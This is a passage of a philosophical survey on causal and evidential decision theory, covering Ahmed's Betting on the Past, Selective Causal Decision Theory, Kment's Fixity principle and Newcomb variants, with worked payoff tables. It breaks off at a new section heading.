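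According to Kment, Joyce also thinks that an agent who is very confident of a deterministic law, but not certain of it, has no real choice if the law holds. On this view, the agent should compare its options only on the assumption that the law fails, which favours Bet 1 in a bet like Ahmed's. Kment doubts that the law would rule out a real choice, because the past might determine an action precisely by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also describes a bet on determinism itself.

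| | Determinism | Indeterminism |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on determinism | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Bets on indeterminism | −1,000,000 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 in determinism whichever bet it considers. If it looks only at the right-hand column, it will bet on indeterminism for the sake of $1, despite being 99% sure that this will cost it $1 million. Joyce might answer that both columns belong in the calculation because neither fixes an act here. But then he can't dismiss deterministic possibilities just because the agent would have no real choice in them, and his reason for dismissing them has to come from how the table is drawn.

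### Barbara and Ian

Sandgren and Williamson's most direct challenge to the No Decision response is a case they call Betting on the Past 2. It has two bets and three states, and each state settles which bet the agent takes.

| | P (settles the second bet) | Q (settles the first bet) | R (settles the first bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. On Joyce's view, neither has a decision to make, so decision theory offers them no advice, yet they seem to need different advice. The laws allow the second bet to pay only 100, and the first to pay either −100 or 200. Barbara expects to lose 100 on the first bet, while Ian expects to gain 200. Sandgren and Williamson conclude that Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first. If we count only the outcomes the laws allow,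 the first bet is better for anyone whose credence in R, on the assumption that they take that bet, is more than two thirds.

Ordinary CDT also recommends the second bet to Barbara and the first to Ian. If each has credence 0.98 in the favoured state and 0.01 in each of the others, the first bet is worth −96 to Barbara and 195 to Ian, and the second is worth 1 to both. So the case is a problem for the No Decision response but not for CDT itself.

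The advice to Barbara is odd because she is nearly sure of a state that settles that she will take the first bet, so she is being told to do what she is almost certain she won't do. The example doesn't need this near-certainty, which someone might take to show that she has no real decision. Suppose instead that Barbara and Ian each have credence 0.5 in P, and that Barbara gives 0.49 to Q and 0.01 to R while Ian does the reverse. Neither now has any idea which bet they will take. Under CDT the first bet is worth −47 to Barbara and 97 to Ian, and the second is worth 50 to both, so they still need different advice.

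A defender of Joyce could say that Barbara should *hope* to find herself taking the second bet and Ian the first, and that this is a matter of welcome news, not rational choice. That is consistent but awkward for a causal decision theorist, who can then tell Barbara and Ian only how EDT would rank the bets. The response also doesn't help in another of Sandgren and Williamson's cases, where each state rules out only one of three options, because the agent still has a choice in every state.

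### The two-boxer's missing opportunity

Causal decision theorists also appeal to what was open to an agent when they explain why two-boxers end up with less money. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence. Most two-boxers face a box that was empty from the start, so they could never have got the million and can't be criticised for leaving without it.

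Ahmed tests this defence with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to show that people can be responsible for things they couldn't have avoided doing. Jones votes by pressing a button, M for McCain or O for Obama. Black, a neurosurgeon who wants Obama to win, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern of activity that always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to press M, and sometimes appears when he doesn't. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons. Frankfurt's followers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never intervened.

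Now suppose that, if the chip finds the pattern, Black reprograms the voting machine instead of interfering with Jones's brain, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press M, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

Finally, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. Pressing O always pays $1,000. If the chip finds the pattern, Black arranges for either button to pay an extra $1,000,000. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

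Ahmed argues that Jones can't use the opportunity defence. Jones had an opportunity to press M, since Black did nothing to stop him, but no opportunity to press M *without* getting the million. Black stood ready to prevent that, just as he had with a vote for McCain. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

One objection is that Jones couldn't have pressed M, because the pattern that always precedes it was missing. Ahmed answers that a fact about Jones's own brain doesn't take away an opportunity the way outside interference does, and that Jones could have waited and pressed M later. He also suggests that the pattern needn't be necessary for pressing M, as long as pressing M without it is very unlikely. A man locked in a room behind a combination lock with 100 million settings has no real opportunity to leave, though no law of nature stops him from guessing the combination.

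A causal decision theorist has a better reply, which is to define opportunities by counterfactuals, so that Jones had an opportunity to get the million only if he would have got it by taking some option he had. He wouldn't have, because the chip had found nothing and Black had not added the million. Ahmed grants this, but points out that on the same definition Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original case. The chip had found nothing there either, so Black was not going to interfere, and if Jones had chosen McCain he would have voted for him. Ahmed concludes that anyone who thinks Black took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain must give up the opportunity defence in the money case.

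Two-boxers may be willing to accept that consequence. Ahmed doubts that this excuses them, and cites an example of William MacAskill's in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. He thinks it would be reasonable to blame someone who took both. Committed causal decision theorists could answer that the higher stakes don't affect their argument, because nothing the chooser did could have changed whether the wish was there.

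The counterfactual definition also creates a problem for anyone who combines the opportunity defence with the No Decision response. If P is true and an agent takes Bet 2, then on Lewis's account it would have won $10 by taking Bet 1, so by this definition it had an opportunity to do better. Joyce says that an agent in a deterministic case could not have done better, where "could" covers only what the past and the laws allow. In that sense, if determinism is true, a two-boxer couldn't have taken one box either. A causal decision theorist who offers both defences has to explain why the meaning of "could" changes between them.

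Compatibilists who accept that Betting on the Past is a real decision don't have this problem. But they have to rank the two bets, so they must either count the $10 in favour of Bet 1 or find a principled way to leave it out.

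## Removing law-breaking outcomes from the table

Lewis's formula gives both cells in a column the same weight, so an agent in Betting on the Past can ignore the $10 prize only by having no credence in P at all. Sandgren and Williamson change the formula so that the agent can ignore one cell and keep the rest of its column. They call the result Selective Causal Decision Theory. It has three steps:

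1. Mark each combination of an option and a state that would involve a violation of the laws of nature.
2. For each option, leave out the states in its marked cells and scale up the credences in the other states until they add up to 1.
3. Calculate each option's causal expected utility with these adjusted credences, and choose an option with the highest value. An option is eligible only if at least one of its cells is unmarked.

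The columns must still be dependency hypotheses. For an option *A*, let *D*(*A*) be the proposition that one of the states that rule out *A* is true. The agent's renormalised credence in a state, for the purpose of evaluating *A*, is its credence in that state on the assumption that *D*(*A*) is false. The value of *A* is then

*U*ᵣ(*A*) = Σᵢ *C*(*K*ᵢ | not *D*(*A*)) × *u*(*A*, *K*ᵢ)

Marked cells contribute nothing to this sum, because a state that rules out *A* has zero probability given that *D*(*A*) is false. If *A* has no marked cells, the agent is certain that *D*(*A*) is false, and the formula is the same as Lewis's. The new theory therefore agrees with CDT whenever the table has no marked cells.

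In Betting on the Past, P rules out Bet 1 and "not P" rules out Bet 2.

| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | excluded | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | excluded |

- Bet 1: *C*(not P | not P) × (−1) = −1
- Bet 2: *C*(P | P) × 1 = 1

Bet 2 is better by 2, however confident the agent is in P. Simone's case works the same way. H rules out accepting the bet, so only "not H" remains in the row for accepting, and her credence in it there rises from 0.01 to 1. Accepting is therefore worth −10, and refusing is worth 0. Her calculation is also now stable, because neither value changes as she becomes more or less inclined to bet.

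If Simone were completely certain of H, every state she took seriously would rule out accepting the bet, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The condition in the third step handles such cases by making the option ineligible.

The scaling is needed because without it, a fee that applies to both options can change Simone's choice when it shouldn't. If we drop the marked cells and don't scale, accepting the bet is worth 0.01 × (−10) = −0.10, which is still worse than 0, so she refuses. But if she has to pay $100 whichever option she takes, accepting is worth 0.01 × (−110) = −1.10 and refusing is worth −100. She would then accept only because most of the accepting row's weight is missing. With scaling, the values are −110 and −100, and she still refuses.

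### When only some states settle the choice

In both cases, the credences don't affect the calculation. They matter again in a case that Sandgren and Williamson call Uncertain of Determinism, which adds a state where nothing determines the agent's choice. The payoffs differ slightly from Ahmed's, and brackets mark the outcomes the laws forbid.

| | P (settles Bet 2) | Q (settles Bet 1) | R (settles neither) |
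|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | (10) | 1 | 10 |
| Bet 2 | 2 | (−10) | −10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 whatever the agent believes, since Bet 1 has the higher number in every column. Under Selective Causal Decision Theory, the values are

- Bet 1: *C*(Q | not P) × 1 + *C*(R | not P) × 10
- Bet 2: *C*(P | not Q) × 2 + *C*(R | not Q) × (−10)

Three agents with different credences would get these results:

| Credences in P, Q and R | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
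|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.98, 0.001, 0.019 | 9.55 | 1.77 |

The first agent should take Bet 2 and the other two should take Bet 1. If P and Q are equally likely, Bet 2 is better only when the credence in R is below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The threshold is this low because Bet 1 pays $20 more than Bet 2 in R, while Bet 2's lawful payoff under P is only $1 more than Bet 1's lawful payoff under Q.

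Sandgren and Williamson say that if an agent is nearly certain of P on the assumption that Q is false, it would be misguided to recommend Bet 1 for the sake of an impossible prize. But Bet 1 can still be the right choice for the third agent, because R would allow this agent to win $10 lawfully. The agent is 98% confident that the laws and the past rule out Bet 1, but if Bet 1 is possible, R is 19 times as likely as Q.

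In Partial Determination, each of three states rules out one of three options and leaves the other two open. Suppose the agent has equal credence in each state.

| | P | Q | R | CDT | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | (100) | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 10 | (0) | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 | (0) | 6.7 | 10 |

CDT favours Option 1 because of a prize of 100 that the laws forbid. Once the agent excludes this outcome, Option 1 can yield only 0, while Options 2 and 3 can each yield only 10. Sandgren and Williamson conclude that Options 2 and 3 are both permissible and that Option 1 is absurd, no matter how confident the agent is in P.

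A causal decision theorist might hope that the agent would lose confidence in P as it became inclined to take Option 1. Sandgren and Williamson check this using Joyce's model of deliberation, in which the agent keeps revising its credences as its inclinations change. They assume that taking any option would leave the two states that allow it equally likely. Deliberation then settles where all three options are worth 100/19 (about 5.3) and the agent has credence 17/19 that it will take Option 1. So CDT either permits Option 1 or recommends a random choice that heavily favours it.

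### Removing a cell, not a column

Deleting a whole column can't remove only the law-breaking outcomes. In Betting on the Past, deleting the P column to remove the impossible $10 prize leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and −$10 for Bet 2. Deleting the other column to remove the impossible $10 penalty leaves $10 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. Bet 1 comes out ahead both times because each deletion also removes a lawful outcome and leaves a forbidden one. Deleting both columns would remove both forbidden outcomes but leave the agent with no payoffs to compare.

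It would also misrepresent what the agent believes. The agent may think P is probably true, and P is compatible with taking Bet 2. Only the combination of P and Bet 1 is impossible. Removing that cell lets the agent keep its credence in P and stop counting the prize.

However, P now has a weight of 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, although the agent has no influence over P. The case for two-boxing relied on giving such a proposition the same weight for each option, so a causal decision theorist needs a good reason to use different weights here.

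### Determinists who exclude nothing

A determinist thinks that most of the outcomes they consider would break a law, since they will take only one of their options. But the first step applies only to outcomes that the agent can identify as forbidden. At a roulette wheel, a determinist believes that the past and the laws have settled both their bet and where the ball will land. They don't know which bet has been settled, and "the ball lands on 17" doesn't rule out any of the bets they could make. So they mark no cells and calculate as CDT recommends.

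In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) describe a scientist who is nearly certain of a deterministic theory L and is about to either endorse or deny it in a paper, caring only about being right. If L is true, L and the past determine what the scientist will write, but the scientist has no idea which conclusion that is, so both are compatible with L as far as they can tell. With a credence of 0.99 in L and a utility of 1 for being right, endorsing L has an expected utility of 0.99 and denying it has an expected utility of 0.01.

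Then a physicist friend reports discovering that the truth of L determines that the scientist will not endorse L. The scientist is as confident in L as before, but can no longer be right by endorsing it, because the endorsement won't happen if L is true and would be mistaken if L is false. Endorsing L is now worth 0 and denying it is still worth 0.01, so the scientist should deny a theory that they are 99% sure is true. This sounds strange, but it follows from the stipulation that the scientist cares only about being right and has no third option, such as leaving out the conclusion.

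In these examples, the agent knows or is certain which outcomes would break a law. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether anything less would be enough.

### Why forbidden outcomes are irrelevant

Sandgren and Williamson justify the first step by arguing that it is futile to aim at something the laws forbid. An agent considers what an option would bring about to find out whether the option is a good means to something it values. Suppose the agent is certain that facts outside its influence prevent the actual world from being one in which it takes the option and gets the outcome. Then taking the option isn't a way to get that outcome.

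Sandgren and Williamson accept that the counterfactual may still be true. If H is true, Simone would win the car if she bet, because she wins it in the nearest world where she bets. But that world has different laws from ours, so they call the counterfactual true but irrelevant to her decision. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, "If I took both boxes, I would get $1,000 more" is both true and relevant, because the laws allow either choice whatever the box contains.

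The same reasoning applies to losses. The agent would lose $10 by taking Bet 2 if "not P" were true, but it is certain that it won't lose $10 that way, so this is no reason to avoid the bet. An agent that excluded only impossible gains, and not impossible losses, would be making a different mistake.

Breaking a law is enough to exclude an outcome, but Sandgren and Williamson don't claim that it is necessary. A soldier might learn from an oracle or a time traveller that they will die in tomorrow's battle, or a gambler might know that God has foreordained that they will lose. Sandgren and Williamson say such people might also consider disregarding the outcomes they have been told won't happen. Someone who disagrees can leave those cells unmarked, and the theory will then give the same advice as CDT.

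The drawback of this flexibility is that much of the theory's advice will depend on which outcomes aren't worth taking seriously, and the first step specifies only how to treat those outcomes once they are identified. There is a clear reason not to count law-breaking outcomes, but to handle the oracle's predictions, the theory needs a further account of when foreknowledge puts an outcome out of reach.

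### The charge of disguised evidentialism

CDT's defenders object that EDT recommends options for being good news, even when those options do nothing to bring the good news about. Selective Causal Decision Theory seems open to a similar complaint. In Betting on the Past, taking Bet 1 is conclusive evidence against P. Perhaps the agent excludes the $10 prize because of that evidence and merely describes this as respecting the laws.

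Sandgren and Williamson reply that the agent excludes the prize because of its beliefs about the laws, which it holds without supposing that it takes either bet, and not because its credence in P given that it takes Bet 1 is zero. It knows that P and Bet 1 are not nomologically possible together, and this belief is one of the "fixed points" in its deliberation. The same belief explains why taking Bet 1 is evidence against P.

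Sandgren and Williamson also answer Ahmed, who argues that any theory worth calling causal must give the forbidden outcomes some weight. In his view, causal decision theorists evaluate an option by considering what would happen if they took it, even when they are certain that the world where it happens isn't the actual one. Sandgren and Williamson think this is true of the expected utility calculation, but that an agent can first use facts about the actual world to decide which outcomes to include in the calculation.

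The ordinary Newcomb problem is one test of their reply, because the two kinds of reasoning give different results there. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is absent, but the laws allow the agent to take both boxes and get $1,001,000, so that outcome stays in the table with its full weight. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does under CDT, while EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000.

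Uncertain of Determinism allows a more demanding test because it contains some forbidden outcomes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.48 in P, 0.48 in Q and 0.04 in R. It also thinks that if nothing determines its choice, it is 90% likely to take Bet 1.

| | Selective Causal Decision Theory | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Bet 2 | 1.08 | 1.90 |

EDT recommends Bet 2 because taking it would be evidence against R, the only state where Bet 2 can lawfully lose $10. Selective Causal Decision Theory differs from EDT because it ignores this evidence. R allows the agent to take either bet, so the theory gives R the same weight in both rows here and recommends Bet 1.

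The two theories coincide when every state settles which option the agent takes. The agent is then certain that it takes *A* if and only if *D*(*A*) is false. Assuming that *D*(*A*) is false is therefore the same as assuming that it takes *A*, and the renormalised credences are the evidential ones. Both theories therefore value the bets in Betting on the Past at −1 and 1. Sandgren and Williamson can say that they use these numbers for a different reason, but a critic can reply that the second step still values Bet 2 on the assumption that P is true if the agent chooses it.

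Betting on Betting, a case from Williamson and Sandgren's later article, makes their reply harder to accept. Someone offers an agent a bet that costs $10 if the agent actually takes it and pays $100 if the agent actually doesn't. Turning the bet down pays nothing. As in Betting on the Past, "actually" refers to our world even when the agent considers what would happen in another.

| | Actually bets | Actually doesn't bet |
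|---|---|---|
| Bets | −10 | (100) |
| Doesn't bet | (0) | 0 |

CDT recommends betting as long as the agent's credence that it will bet is below 10/11. Williamson and Sandgren exclude the $100 prize, so the bet is worth −10, which is clearly the sensible result. But no law of nature rules out the prize. The agent excludes it because it is certain that it can't take the bet in the actual world while being someone who actually doesn't take it. This is hard to distinguish from noticing that, given that it bets, its credence in the right-hand column is zero. The reply about unconditional beliefs is convincing for outcomes that break a law, but less so for exclusions like this one.

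### Newcomb's problem with known laws

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) judges Sandgren and Williamson's theory by three aims: avoiding Ahmed's counterexamples, allowing an agent to deliberate while believing that its choice may be predetermined, and recommending two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Solomon thinks the theory does an "admirable job" on the first two, but doubts that it achieves the third, which is causal decision theory's "raison d'être".

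These aims can conflict because the reasoning that justifies two-boxing also gives weight to impossible combinations of options and states, as Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*.

Kment's Pre-Determined Newcomb case can illustrate the difficulty, although it isn't taken from Solomon's reply. The agent is certain that facts outside its influence, including known laws and facts about the past, guarantee that the prediction is correct and that the predictor has filled the box accordingly. Those facts rule out taking both boxes if the million is there, and taking only one if it isn't.

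| | Million present | Million absent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | excluded |
| Takes both boxes | excluded | 1,000 |

Under Sandgren and Williamson's procedure, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000. The agent still has no influence over what is in the opaque box, and in each column taking both boxes would still yield $1,000 more. The dominance argument for two-boxing therefore still applies, but the theory recommends one-boxing.

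Sandgren and Williamson could accept this result. Kment, who evaluates the options differently, also favours one-boxing here, and notes that some philosophers have been tempted to one-box when the prediction is certain to be correct. The two-boxer's $1,001,000 is as unreachable as the $10 prize in Betting on the Past, so it would be hard to exclude one and count the other. But accepting the result means limiting the dominance argument to cases where the laws allow all the outcomes it compares. Two-boxing would then be right in many Newcomb problems but wrong in some others, even though the agent has no more influence in those.

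Excluding impossible cells can also lead to one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem with a 99% forecast. If the agent is certain of determinism and splits each column according to which choice the past and the laws determine, the cells that remain give each option the value EDT assigns it. Sandgren and Williamson can rule out this table because a dependency hypothesis contains only what is needed to specify the outcome each option would have. The payoffs depend on what is in the box, so the columns shouldn't mention what determined the choice.

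Sandgren and Williamson use the same rule against another argument of Ahmed's. Ahmed treats any predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If those two possibilities were the columns of the decision table, excluding the impossible outcomes would lead to one-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Sandgren and Williamson reply that these columns are not dependency hypotheses.

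A small change to the payoffs shows how much depends on this rule. This example is not Solomon's or Kment's. Suppose the agent in the ordinary problem also receives one cent if the past and the actual laws determine that it takes one box. The payoffs now depend on what determined the choice, so the dependency hypotheses have to include it.

| | Million present; one box settled | Million present; both settled | Million absent; one box settled | Million absent; both settled |
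|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000.01 | excluded | 0.01 | excluded |
| Takes both boxes | excluded | 1,001,000 | excluded | 1,000 |

Taking one box is worth 990,000.01 and taking both is worth 11,000. The theory favoured two-boxing by 1,000 before the agent had a chance of the extra cent. It now favours one-boxing by about 979,000, though the agent has learned nothing about the box, the predictor or its own choice.

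Sandgren and Williamson accept that the way an agent frames a decision matters, and that including information about what the laws determine changes which outcomes are worth taking seriously. But they object to Joyce by asking why caring about such information should affect whether someone has a decision to make. Joyce could raise a similar objection to their view by asking why caring about it to the extent of one cent should reverse the decision.

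An agent avoids this reversal if it always supposes that nothing has predetermined its choice. *Betting on Freedom* (Solomon 2021) defends this policy under the name Libertarian Decision Theory. Such an agent has no law-breaking outcomes to exclude in any of these Newcomb problems, so it can take both boxes in all of them, including the one with the extra cent. However, it also takes Bet 1 in Betting on the Past.

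## Judging each option on the assumption that the facts allow it

Sandgren and Williamson keep the idea that an agent should choose whatever would bring about the best results, but they exclude results that the laws of nature forbid. Kment thinks the idea itself is mistaken. In his theory, the agent holds fixed every fact that its decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and evaluates each option on the assumption that those facts allow it.

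### The Button case

Kment adapts an example from Christopher Hitchcock to show that causing good results isn't what matters. An agent and Mary each have a button on their desk. If either presses a button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow morning. The department responds only to the first press and then disconnects both buttons. The agent's button will disappear at 8 p.m., and the agent is certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards, whatever the agent does. The agent wants the world to improve but doesn't care who causes the improvement.

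If the agent presses its button, it will cause the improvement, and if it doesn't, Mary will. The world will improve either way, so pressing is no better than not pressing. An agent that wanted its own act to cause as much good as possible would still press.

CDT in its usual counterfactual form gets this right, because the world would improve whichever option the agent took. A causal decision theorist might respond to Ahmed's bets by dropping counterfactuals and directly counting what each act would cause, but this version of the theory gives the wrong result in Button. Kment concludes that the causal decision theorist faces a dilemma, since the counterfactual version gives the wrong result in Betting on the Past.

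He suggests that the agent should instead take Mary's press as given and ask which option is then best. On that assumption, both are equally good.

### Unaffected facts and Fixity

Kment defines a fact as unaffected by a decision if it is distinct from the options themselves and is not causally downstream of the decision. A fact is causally downstream if a chain of causes leads to it from the agent's forming the intention it forms, or from the agent's not forming one of the alternatives. If there is no backwards causation, all facts about the past and the laws are unaffected, as are some facts about the future, such as the fact that Mary presses her button.

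Determinism makes the definition harder to apply. Under determinism, the laws and yesterday's state of the world entail everything that will happen tomorrow. In the theories Kment considers, the laws and tomorrow's state also entail everything that happened yesterday. A full description of the laws and yesterday's state is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as a full description of the laws and tomorrow's state. Kment counts the first description as unaffected because it is only about the laws and the past. The second may not count as unaffected, since tomorrow's state may include results of the decision. So whether a fact is unaffected depends on what it is about as well as on which worlds make it true.

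Kment's central principle, Fixity, applies to facts that the agent is certain its choice doesn't affect. The agent must remain certain of these facts when it supposes that it takes any of its options. So if such a fact and an option together entail an outcome, the option is worth exactly what that outcome is worth.

In Betting on the Past, the agent is certain that the actual laws allow Bet 1 only if P is false, and Bet 2 only if P is true. This connection is a fact about the laws, so Fixity requires the agent to hold it fixed when supposing either option. Bet 1 is therefore worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1.

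A causal decision theorist can point out that P is unaffected too. CDT therefore gives P the same credence in both rows, but the agent then can't stay certain of the connection between P and the bets. Kment keeps that certainty and lets the credence in P differ between rows. Fixity permits this because it holds fixed only what the agent is certain of. Someone who thinks the agent should hold fixed all its beliefs about unaffected matters, including uncertain ones, will find Fixity too weak, but under determinism no theory can hold them all fixed.

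### Real value

Kment first builds his theory for agents who are certain that the unaffected facts allow every option. If there is no backwards causation, this requires that nothing has already determined the choice. He also assumes that each option, together with the unaffected facts, determines the outcome.

An option's *real value* is the value of the outcome it has in every possible world where the agent takes it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die. If it landed on one, box X holds $1,000; otherwise box Y does. The other box is empty. The agent must choose a box without seeing the die, which in fact landed on one. The real value of taking X is therefore 1,000 and that of taking Y is 0. Given what it believes, the agent ought to take Y, and this is the sense of "ought" that decision theory is about. In another sense, the agent ought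 to take X, because the money is there.

To make that choice, the agent can use each option's *expected real value*, which is the average of the real values it might have, weighted by the agent's credences. This is about 167 for X and 833 for Y. Let each *b* be a full description of how the unaffected facts might be. The expected real value of an option *A* is then

*ERV*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*b*) × *u*(*A*, *b*)

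This resembles Lewis's formula, but each of Kment's columns includes every unaffected fact, whether or not it has anything to do with the payoffs.

Kment supports the formula with a version of the argument about what an agent would choose if it could see into Newcomb's opaque box. In this version, a perfectly rational adviser shares the agent's options and preferences and knows all the unaffected facts, so it makes sense for the agent to defer to the adviser. The agent doesn't know how the adviser would value an option, so it should use its best estimate of that value, which under Kment's assumptions equals the option's expected real value.

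If the unaffected facts rule out an option, the agent takes it in no possible world where those facts hold, so the option has no real value. In Betting on the Past, exactly one of the bets has a real value, and the agent doesn't know which, so the expected real value of each bet is undefined. This is the same problem as the blank cells in Solomon's version of the table.

### Two ways to fill the gap

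When an option has no real value because no possible world matches ours in all the unaffected facts, the agent can instead use the worlds that match most closely. Kment thinks people already do this when they use counterfactuals. He adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17 before a random draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that they would have won if they had bought it, since buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw. But it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used a different, equally fair machine, because the choice of machine is part of what caused the result. In both cases, people hold fixed what the supposed change wouldn't affect.

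CDT, on this reading, uses real values where they exist and counterfactual values where they don't. Kment instead keeps real value and changes the credences. The agent estimates an option's real value on the assumption that it has one, which means assuming that the unaffected facts allow the option. He calls the result *conditional expected real value*:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*b* | the facts allow *A*) × *u*(*A*, *b*)

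The sum includes only descriptions *b* that are compatible with *A*. CDT and Kment's method both start with the agent's credences in possible worlds and adjust them to find the value of each option. CDT evaluates Bet 1 by moving the credence in each world where the agent takes Bet 2 to the nearest world where the agent takes Bet 1, a procedure called imaging. In Betting on the Past, imaging moves credence from lawful worlds to worlds that contain a miracle. Kment's method first discards the worlds whose unaffected facts rule out the option and scales up the credences in the rest. Any credence that still has to move goes only to worlds with the same unaffected facts.

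If the agent has credence 0.9 in P, the results are as follows.

| | P true (0.9) | P false (0.1) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 by imaging | 0.9 moves to law-breaking worlds that pay 10 | 0.1 stays in worlds that pay −1 | 8.9 |
| Bet 2 by imaging | 0.9 stays in worlds that pay 1 | 0.1 moves to law-breaking worlds that pay −10 | −0.1 |
| Bet 1 by Kment's method | Weight falls to 0 | Weight rises to 1, pays −1 | −1 |
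| Bet 2 by Kment's method | Weight rises to 1, pays 1 | Weight falls to 0 | 1 |

Kment's main argument for his method is that imaging can violate Fixity by giving weight to worlds where something the agent is certain of, such as the connection between P and the bets, is false. He calls reflection on such worlds "a form of wishful thinking that has no place in rational choice." He also sees no good reason to substitute counterfactual value for real value. The idea of a well-informed adviser explains why real value matters, but such an adviser would assign no value to an option that the facts rule out.

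An agent assumes that the facts allow an option because otherwise there is no real value to estimate, so the method doesn't depend on any view about free will.

A causal decision theorist could try to keep imaging but avoid miracles by holding that the nearest worlds obey our laws and differ slightly from ours throughout the past. This gives the right answer in Betting on the Past, because P would then be false if the agent took Bet 1. But Kment shows that the problem returns if the bet is changed. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the proposition is now that *yesterday's actual state*, together with the laws of whichever world is under consideration, entails that the agent takes Bet 2. The nearest worlds have the same laws as ours, and the proposition always refers to our own yesterday, so it has the same truth value whichever bet the agent takes, and Bet 1 is again better by 9. Imaging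 therefore gives the wrong answer even without miracles, because it still moves credence to worlds that conflict with something the agent knows.

McNamara isn't sure that worlds the agent knows to be non-actual are irrelevant in every decision, and offers a version of CDT that avoids them in another way. The context determines which questions must have the same answer in the nearest worlds. In Newcomb's problem, the only such question is how much money is in the opaque box, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. Betting on the Past raises one question about the past and another about the laws, and the agent can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed, which gives each bet the same value as in EDT. This gives causal decision theorists another way to choose Bet 2, but they need a rule for which questions a context raises.

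*Fixing the Past and the Laws* objects to the idea that an agent should choose Bet 2 because the past would then have been different. Even if P is true whenever the agent lowers its hand, Schwarz argues, it isn't true *because* the agent lowers its hand, so it's hard to see why P should make the act any good. He aims this at the view that the nearest worlds have a different past, but it applies equally to Kment's theory. Button doesn't fully answer the objection. It shows that an option may deserve no extra credit for good that it causes, but in Betting on the Past, Kment also needs the claim that an option can deserve credit for good that it doesn't cause.

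### When the theory follows EDT and when it follows CDT

Suppose the agent is certain that unaffected facts settle whether it takes *A*. Those facts then allow *A* if and only if the agent takes it. Assuming that the facts allow *A* is therefore the same as assuming that the agent takes *A*, so the theory gives *A* the same value as EDT does.

If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts allow each of its options, assuming that they allow *A* changes nothing. The nearest worlds where it takes *A* match ours in every unaffected fact, so real value and counterfactual value are the same. The theory therefore agrees with CDT.

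For an agent who isn't certain either way, Kment proves that the value of *A* is a weighted average:

*U*(*A*) = *w* × (evidential value of *A* if the facts settle the matter) + (1 − *w*) × (causal value of *A* if they don't)

The weight *w* is the agent's credence that the facts settle whether it takes *A*, *on the assumption that they allow A*. This can be very different from the agent's overall credence that the facts settle its choice, and it can differ between options.

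One of the agents in Uncertain of Determinism had credence 0.98 in P, which settles Bet 2, 0.001 in Q, which settles Bet 1, and 0.019 in R, which settles neither. It was therefore 98.1% confident that something had settled its choice. But if the facts allow Bet 1, P is false. That leaves only Q and R, and R is 19 times as likely, so *w* for Bet 1 is just 0.05. For Bet 2 it is about 0.981. With the lawful payoffs from that case, the values are:

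- Bet 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55
- Bet 2: 0.981 × 2 + 0.019 × (−10) = 1.77

This agent is nearly sure that its choice is predetermined, yet the value of Bet 1 comes almost entirely from the causal part of the formula. Sandgren and Williamson's procedure gives the same values.

Unlike Sandgren and Williamson, Kment openly describes his theory as a hybrid of EDT and CDT. He derives the hybrid from Fixity and the assumption that the facts allow the option, not from sympathy for the idea that agents should seek good news.

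### The dominance principle that survives

The dominance argument for two-boxing relies on a general principle. An agent should prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good in every state and better in some state that might be actual, provided that the states don't depend counterfactually on the choice.

Kment gives up this principle partly because it recommends two-boxing where his theory doesn't. It also recommends Bet 1 in Betting on the Past, so anyone who thinks the agent should take Bet 2 must reject or restrict it.

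His restricted version adds the condition that three credences must be equal for each state: the agent's credence in the state, its credence in the state assuming that the facts allow the first option, and its credence assuming that they allow the second. Betting on the Past fails this test, because the agent's credence in P is 0 assuming that the facts allow Bet 1, but 1 assuming that they allow Bet 2. If the agent is certain that the facts allow both options, neither assumption changes its credences, so the three are equal and dominance reasoning works as causal decision theorists say it does.

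The extra condition is needed because comparing two rows column by column shows which has the higher average only if the columns carry the same weights in both rows. Every theory that values options by weighted averages has a dominance principle of this kind. Kment's principle differs from the causal one because his theory allows the weights to change between rows in more cases.

### A sudden change in value

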